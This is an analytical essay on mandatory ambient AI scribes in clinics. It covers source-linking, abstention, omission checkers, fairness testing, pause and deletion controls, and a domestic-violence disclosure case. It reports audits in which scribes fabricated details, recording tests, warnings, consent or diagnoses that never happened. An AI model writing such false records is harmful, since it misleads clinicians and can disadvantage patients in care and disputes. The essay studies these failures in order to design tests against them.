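The law often lets a clinic require a scribe, so a patient or doctor who cannot refuse depends on how the software behaves. This is partly a problem of alignment, meaning how far an AI system's behaviour matches the intentions and legitimate interests of the people it serves. A scribe serves at least five parties: the patient, the clinician, the employer, the vendor, and the insurer or government that pays for the visit.

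### Five parties and one note

The patient, doctor, employer, insurer and vendor want different things from the same conversation. When Mrs Pell mentioned her husband's drinking, she may have hoped it would go no further, while her doctor may have wanted it in the note because it explained her poor sleep. The doctor's employer wants to bill the visit in full, and the insurer wants to pay no more than the care justifies. The vendor gains if it can keep the conversation to improve its software. Ursin and Salloch add that the same summary may go to other clinicians, insurers, managers and the patient, who need different information in different language. A summary written in a style that suits one of these readers can be hard for another to follow.

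The employer buys the scribe and can switch vendors if the notes are slow or the price goes up. Patients and doctors have to use whatever it chooses, so the vendor doesn't lose a sale by disappointing them. Someone therefore has to write their interests into the contract and test whether the software protects them.

Some of the requirements below come from published work, and others are inferences from failures researchers have documented. Most of the tests are also inferences.

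### A source for every statement

A doctor who finds an unexpected sentence in a draft has little evidence of where it came from. One physician in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* thought it about equally likely that they had missed the patient's remark or that the scribe had "made it up". Linking each sentence to the spoken words it was based on would settle many of these doubts. If Mrs Pell's draft said she had arm pain, her doctor could click on the sentence and see that it was based only on the doctor's own question.

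The simplest method is to make the model supply the links. The note-writing instructions in *AegisVox* (2026) give the model a fixed list of clinical facts from the conversation. The model must cite at least one fact for every item in the note and copy the supporting quote exactly, so an ordinary program could check that the quote occurs in the transcript. The instructions also require the model to keep the final version when a speaker corrects something, so Mrs Pell's note should list 20 milligrams of lisinopril, not 10.

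A scribe can quote a conversation accurately and still cite the wrong passage for a statement in its note. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two fairly small models could cite the sources for their own summaries of medical dialogues. On a 100-point scale that penalizes both missing and wrong citations, the models scored 34 and 42, while random guessing scored about 31. Using the models' attention weights to identify the sources instead raised the scores to 88 and 94. These weights are numbers inside a model that reflect how much it draws on each part of the input as it writes. This method adds almost no computation, but a vendor that rents its model from another company may not have access to the attention weights.

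A correct link doesn't guarantee that a sentence is true. In the output of the model with medical training, an AI judge rated only 63% of correctly linked passages as fully supported, compared with 42% of the rest. Because the links lead to the transcript, a sentence based on a misheard word will still match its source. Mrs Pell's shake of the head has no words to link to, so her doctor would have to add it, and the software should mark that addition as the doctor's. Reviewers could test the links by reading a random sample of sentences, each with only its linked words, and judging whether those words establish what the sentence says.

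Employers should not expect links to supporting evidence to shorten the review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases that paired the text with evidence from the patient's chart. This helped them find information, but they spent as long reviewing as before because they still had to check everything.

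### Doubts and gaps the doctor can see

Scribes tend to fill gaps instead of marking them. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one patient's name was inaudible in the recording. The scribe should have written "name inaudible", but it called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

A scribe must also record clinical doubt accurately. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) grades a claim as contradicting the clinician's summary if it states as fact something the summary raises only as a possibility, or hedges something the summary states outright. Testers could apply this rule to scribes by staging visits in which the doctor says "possibly" and checking whether the draft keeps that uncertainty.

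Software can also hold back its least reliable statements, which researchers call abstention. Yan and colleagues withheld the fifth of each model's output with the weakest connection to the source, for a clinician to review separately. For the medical model, the fully supported share rose from 61.7% of all output to 72.6% of what remained. The general-purpose model improved by only two or three percentage points. More than a quarter of the medical model's remaining output still lacked full support, though commercial scribes probably use stronger models. Because the method worked differently in the two models, a clinic would need to test it again whenever the vendor changed the model.

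Omissions are harder to handle because the scribe has no sentence to withhold. Fox and colleagues tested AI checkers on 293 notes, each with a known omission. The best conventional checker flagged 8.3% of them and wrongly flagged 6.5% of complete notes. Checkers that first listed the facts in the conversation did better but still missed most of the flawed notes. One that checked each fact separately caught 24.6%, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and one that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Both struggled when the missing fact still appeared under another heading in the note.

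*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes software that maps the concepts in the transcript, compares the map with the draft note, and directs the model to add whatever is missing. This is useful when the draft omits a symptom, but it could also add something the patient had asked the doctor to leave out.

Flags avoid this problem because the doctor decides what to add. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that highlights unsupported sentences in a summary and important sentences in the source that the summary seems to have missed. The system uses labelled examples to set its thresholds so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of the omissions, which was 15% in the main tests. On doctor-patient conversations it highlighted 29% of the source, or about 15 sentences per visit, which leaves the doctor a fair amount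 to read. About one summary in eight still contained an unsupported sentence that the system didn't flag.

Three clinicians then did 75 reviews, about half with the highlights. They found 50.4% of the omissions without highlights and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Including omissions flagged by the software raises the second figure to 79.0%, but clinicians may have ignored some of those flags. The average review with highlights still took about 11 minutes. An automated check found that omissions fell by similar amounts with and without highlights. The study therefore shows that software can point out omissions to doctors, but not that the final notes improve. A test for a clinic should count the omissions in signed notes and allow doctors only their usual review time.

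### Nothing that did not happen

Some false statements record that a clinician did something when nobody did it. In their audit, Fox and colleagues found 32 cases, some of them duplicates, in which a note recorded a planned test as done. In one, the note said the patient had already had a heart tracing that the clinic still had to arrange. In another visit, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the clinician had explained them. One lawsuit alleges that notes contained false statements of consent to the scribe.

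A scribe's errors can favour one party over another. An invented warning about aspirin in the note might help a clinician defend against a malpractice claim and make it harder for the patient to show that nobody warned her. It could also make the visit look more thorough to the insurer.

The *AegisVox* instructions forbid the model to infer examinations, tests or treatments that aren't in the conversation. These failures suggest a stricter design, in which the software, rather than the model, would keep the examination section empty until the clinician spoke or typed a finding. The software would add a statement of consent only when the clinician pressed a button after asking the patient, and the language model would be unable to write one.

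Testers could stage telephone visits without examinations and clinic visits where nobody asks for consent, then count the notes that falsely record an examination or consent. The count should be zero. But even if 300 test visits produce no false notes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a doctor who writes 4,400 notes a year, that would be 44 false notes.

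It is also hard to distinguish translating a conversation into medical terms from inventing findings. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked about hearing voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician liked this, but the paper warns that the phrase may suggest a specific assessment that never took place. A link to the original question would let the next psychiatrist judge whether it did. Under a strict rule against invention, the draft will also leave out examinations that the doctor carried out in silence, like the check of Mrs Pell's ankles, and the doctor will have to add them.

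The scribe should likewise record a diagnosis only if the clinician states or enters one, and otherwise leave the space blank with a reminder. One Toronto patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and a scribe listed it as the primary diagnosis. Testers would also have to check for omitted diagnoses, since one of the three products that Fox and colleagues audited repeatedly left out diagnoses the clinician had stated.

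Whether a scribe passes a test depends on the grading rule. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a study of Thai clinical notes, used an AI grader instructed to accept common diagnostic labels when the context strongly supports them. A scribe could pass that test by recording a diagnosis nobody made. Even if the diagnosis were correct, the doctor would be signing a judgement she had not reached.

### Similar accuracy for every group

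If everyone has to use the scribe, a patient whose speech it transcribes badly cannot ask for typed notes instead. Digital Rights Watch wants Australia's AI Safety Institute to test scribes across accents, languages, genders and cultures, publish the results, and certify approved products. The group also cites a study in which Google's Gemma model played down women's health problems, compared with men's, when it summarized social workers' case notes. So notes can be worse for some patients than for others even if the software transcribes every word correctly.

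Testers could separate these problems by combining the accent test described earlier, which keeps the words the same, with a test that changes only the patient's sex in a written transcript. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in serious errors from 5% to 10% takes about 430 notes per group. A large vendor can test that many notes for many groups, but a small clinic can't.

A system can meet its average target while missing far more omissions for some patients than for others. Bedi and colleagues say their guarantees do not apply to each subgroup. Suppose 10% of patients have an accent the software handles poorly, and the system misses 60% of the omissions in their notes but only 10% in everyone else's. The average is exactly 15%, so the system meets its target. A contract should therefore limit the miss rate for each group large enough to test, and let clinicians switch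 the scribe off for patients in untested groups.

### Control over the recording and the record

Accurate notes would still leave patients and clinicians with little say over what happens to their words. They need eight kinds of protection:

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible recording state | *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* | Ask patients after visits whether the scribe was on, and compare with the log | Blind patients and telephone patients need a sound or a spoken notice |
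| A pause that works | UCSF Health offers a pause; the test is inferred | Say an unusual phrase during a pause, then search the audio, transcript, draft and logs | The doctor may forget to pause or restart |
| Deletion on request | Digital Rights Watch | Request deletion, then search the vendor's systems and backups | A vendor cannot easily remove words from a trained model |
| An equally good unrecorded route | Digital Rights Watch wants refusal without loss of care; the measures are inferred | Compare waiting times, visit lengths and follow-up | Typing takes staff time |
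| No secondary use without separate permission | UCSF Health rules out research and training | Audit the contract and the record of who opened the data | Outsiders cannot easily see how a vendor uses its data |
| No optimization for billing | Inferred | Run the same recordings before and after an update, and compare the codes the notes support | A fuller note can justify a higher code honestly |
| Patient access and correction | UCSF Health offers access to notes and a way to report errors | Time how long a correction takes to reach every copy | Many patients won't read the note |
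| Error reports that reach someone able to act | Topaz and colleagues want clear error attribution; the rest is inferred | Submit a test report and trace it | The vendor may disagree that there is a fault |

A pause should stop the microphone, not just hide the words from the doctor's screen. Some products process sound as it arrives, so the software must also discard any untranscribed audio from the last few seconds before the pause. It must not fill the gap with guesses about what people said.

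Separate permission for secondary use should cover the clinician's voice as well as the patient's. An employer could search recordings for questions a doctor forgot to ask and use those omissions in a disciplinary case. A doctor who has to use the scribe can hardly refuse permission freely, so it would be safer for the employer to agree in the contract not to use recordings for discipline.

Mistakes are easiest to correct while the patient is still in the room. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025), a paper by employees of the scribe maker Corti, proposes extracting facts during the visit and involving the clinician before the software writes the note. A patient who could see these facts might catch a wrong dose or object to a remark about a relative. But some of the Toronto physicians whose scribes showed a live transcript found it distracting, and occasionally stopped the conversation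 to fix mistakes. Showing the patient a short list of the facts at the end of the visit would probably interrupt less.

An error report may need to reach several people. The doctor can correct the note, and the clinic can trace the copies that Sorin and Klang worry about, but only the vendor can fix a fault that will affect the next patient. The Toronto researchers also suggest labelling each note with the scribe that produced it, if any. This would help trace faults but also reveal which visits went unrecorded, and an insurer might draw conclusions from that. The clinic could keep the label in a technical log that insurers cannot see.

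### A disclosure in a clinic where the scribe is always on

Suppose Mrs Pell's clinic now starts the scribe automatically for every visit. She comes back alone about her blood pressure, and the doctor notices a bruise on her arm. She says her husband grabbed her, and the scribe records it. She then asks the doctor to keep this out of her notes, because her husband knows her password and reads them online.

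Digital Rights Watch lists domestic violence among the subjects patients may avoid while being recorded. Mrs Pell has talked about it, but what happens next could put her in danger. No published scribe standard seems to cover this situation in detail, so the steps here are inferences.

If a patient discloses that her husband is violent, the tool should let the doctor stop the recording with one action and then mark the last few minutes for removal. The software should immediately exclude those minutes from the draft, the visit summary, the billing suggestions and anything it sends to her phone. Its omission checker must ignore them too, or it may flag the violence as an important missing fact. The software should not message her to confirm the deletion, because her husband might see the message. It should record that the doctor removed something, but not what it was.

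Mrs Pell might later want the recording as evidence of what she said, so the doctor should explain this and ask what she prefers before the vendor permanently deletes it. If she wants it gone and no law requires the clinic to keep it, the vendor should delete every copy.

The doctor first has to find out whether Mrs Pell is safe to go home and whether any children are at risk. The doctor should also explain the limits of confidentiality, because some places require doctors to report certain injuries, or a child in danger, even if the patient objects.

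After keeping the disclosure off the recording, the doctor still has to decide whether it belongs in the medical record. The doctor has examined an injury and needs to document it. A colleague who sees another bruise in three months may need to know about this one, and a note written on the day could help Mrs Pell if she seeks a protection order. But a note that her husband can read may lead to more violence.

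A reasonable compromise is for the doctor to type a short entry in a part of the record that patients' online accounts don't show and few staff can open. The doctor should read the entry to Mrs Pell and tell her who can see it. If she still objects, the doctor could leave out the cause of the bruise where neither her care nor the law requires it, but should not invent a fall to explain the injury. If the doctor has to record the cause against her wishes, the doctor should tell her before she leaves so that she can plan for it.

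The institution has to make all this possible in advance. It needs a restricted section of the record, a contract that requires the vendor to delete data, and a way to stop notes from appearing online automatically. It should tell patients at the start of each visit that they can ask for a pause, and it should not count paused minutes against a doctor's usage figures. If the software cannot pause reliably, the doctor should be allowed to take the device out of the room.

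The clinic could test the arrangement with an actor who makes the same disclosure and mentions an invented name. Staff would then search for that name in the chart, the patient's online account, the bill and the vendor's systems. If the name turned up anywhere outside the restricted entry, the clinic could not yet keep its promise to a real patient.

### Keeping the audio or deleting it

Most of the checks described here need a recording or a transcript. Once the transcript is gone, a source link has nothing to open, and a patient who disputes a note has only her memory to rely on. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes using scribes' existing transcripts for clinical audit and patient safety. It recommends that the transcripts be verbatim, with timestamps and speaker labels, and that their error rates be measured.

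However, someone could steal any recording the clinic keeps or demand it in a lawsuit. A clinic with ten doctors who each see 4,400 patients a year would hold 44,000 private conversations if it kept them all for a year. If it deleted each one after 30 days, UCSF Health's limit, it would hold about 3,600 at a time.

The conflict is easier to manage because audits and disputes need different recordings. An audit needs only a sample. To estimate a serious error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the clinic would need roughly 460 recordings, or about 1% of the year's visits. It could ask a random selection of patients for separate permission to keep their recordings longer. Patients who agree may have had less sensitive visits, so the audit could miss scribe errors in therapy or sexual health visits.

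A dispute requires only the recording of the visit in question, so the clinic could delete audio by default after a few weeks, counted from when the patient can read the note rather than from the visit. A patient or clinician who reports an error during that time could have the recording kept until someone has settled the question. Both need this power, because a clinic that decides alone could keep the recordings that help its defence and let the others be deleted. If the patient and clinician disagree, for example because the patient wants immediate deletion and the doctor expects a complaint, the clinic needs a rule that both knew before the recording began.

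Some errors will surface only after the clinic has deleted the recording. The clinic could keep the short quotes supporting each statement in the note and delete everything else, but those quotes would lack context. They would also put the patient's exact words in her permanent record, where a doctor would once have written a discreet summary.

### Whether good behaviour can replace the right to refuse

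These requirements would make a mandatory scribe much less harmful. They may matter more to many patients than a right to refuse, since most people accept the scribe and one patient's refusal doesn't correct anyone else's notes. They matter most to a patient who needs the only available specialist and may have no other protection.

But the requirements depend on software that only partly works and on promises that patients cannot check, and patients would not have to trust either if they could refuse the scribe.

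A mandate would also remove a safeguard for clinicians, who could no longer decide whether the scribe suits a visit. That decision is the first step in the "Choose, Capture, Check" approach that Kuhn recommends. The other two are speaking so that the scribe picks up what matters and reviewing the draft for its typical errors.

Two of the requirements would also undo the mandate. Offering an equally good unrecorded route effectively gives people a right to refuse, and a patient who may pause the scribe whenever she likes can pause it for the whole visit. To keep the mandate, a clinic would have to prevent pausing for the whole visit, perhaps by allowing pauses only for certain subjects. But Mrs Pell would then have to name the subject while the scribe was still recording.
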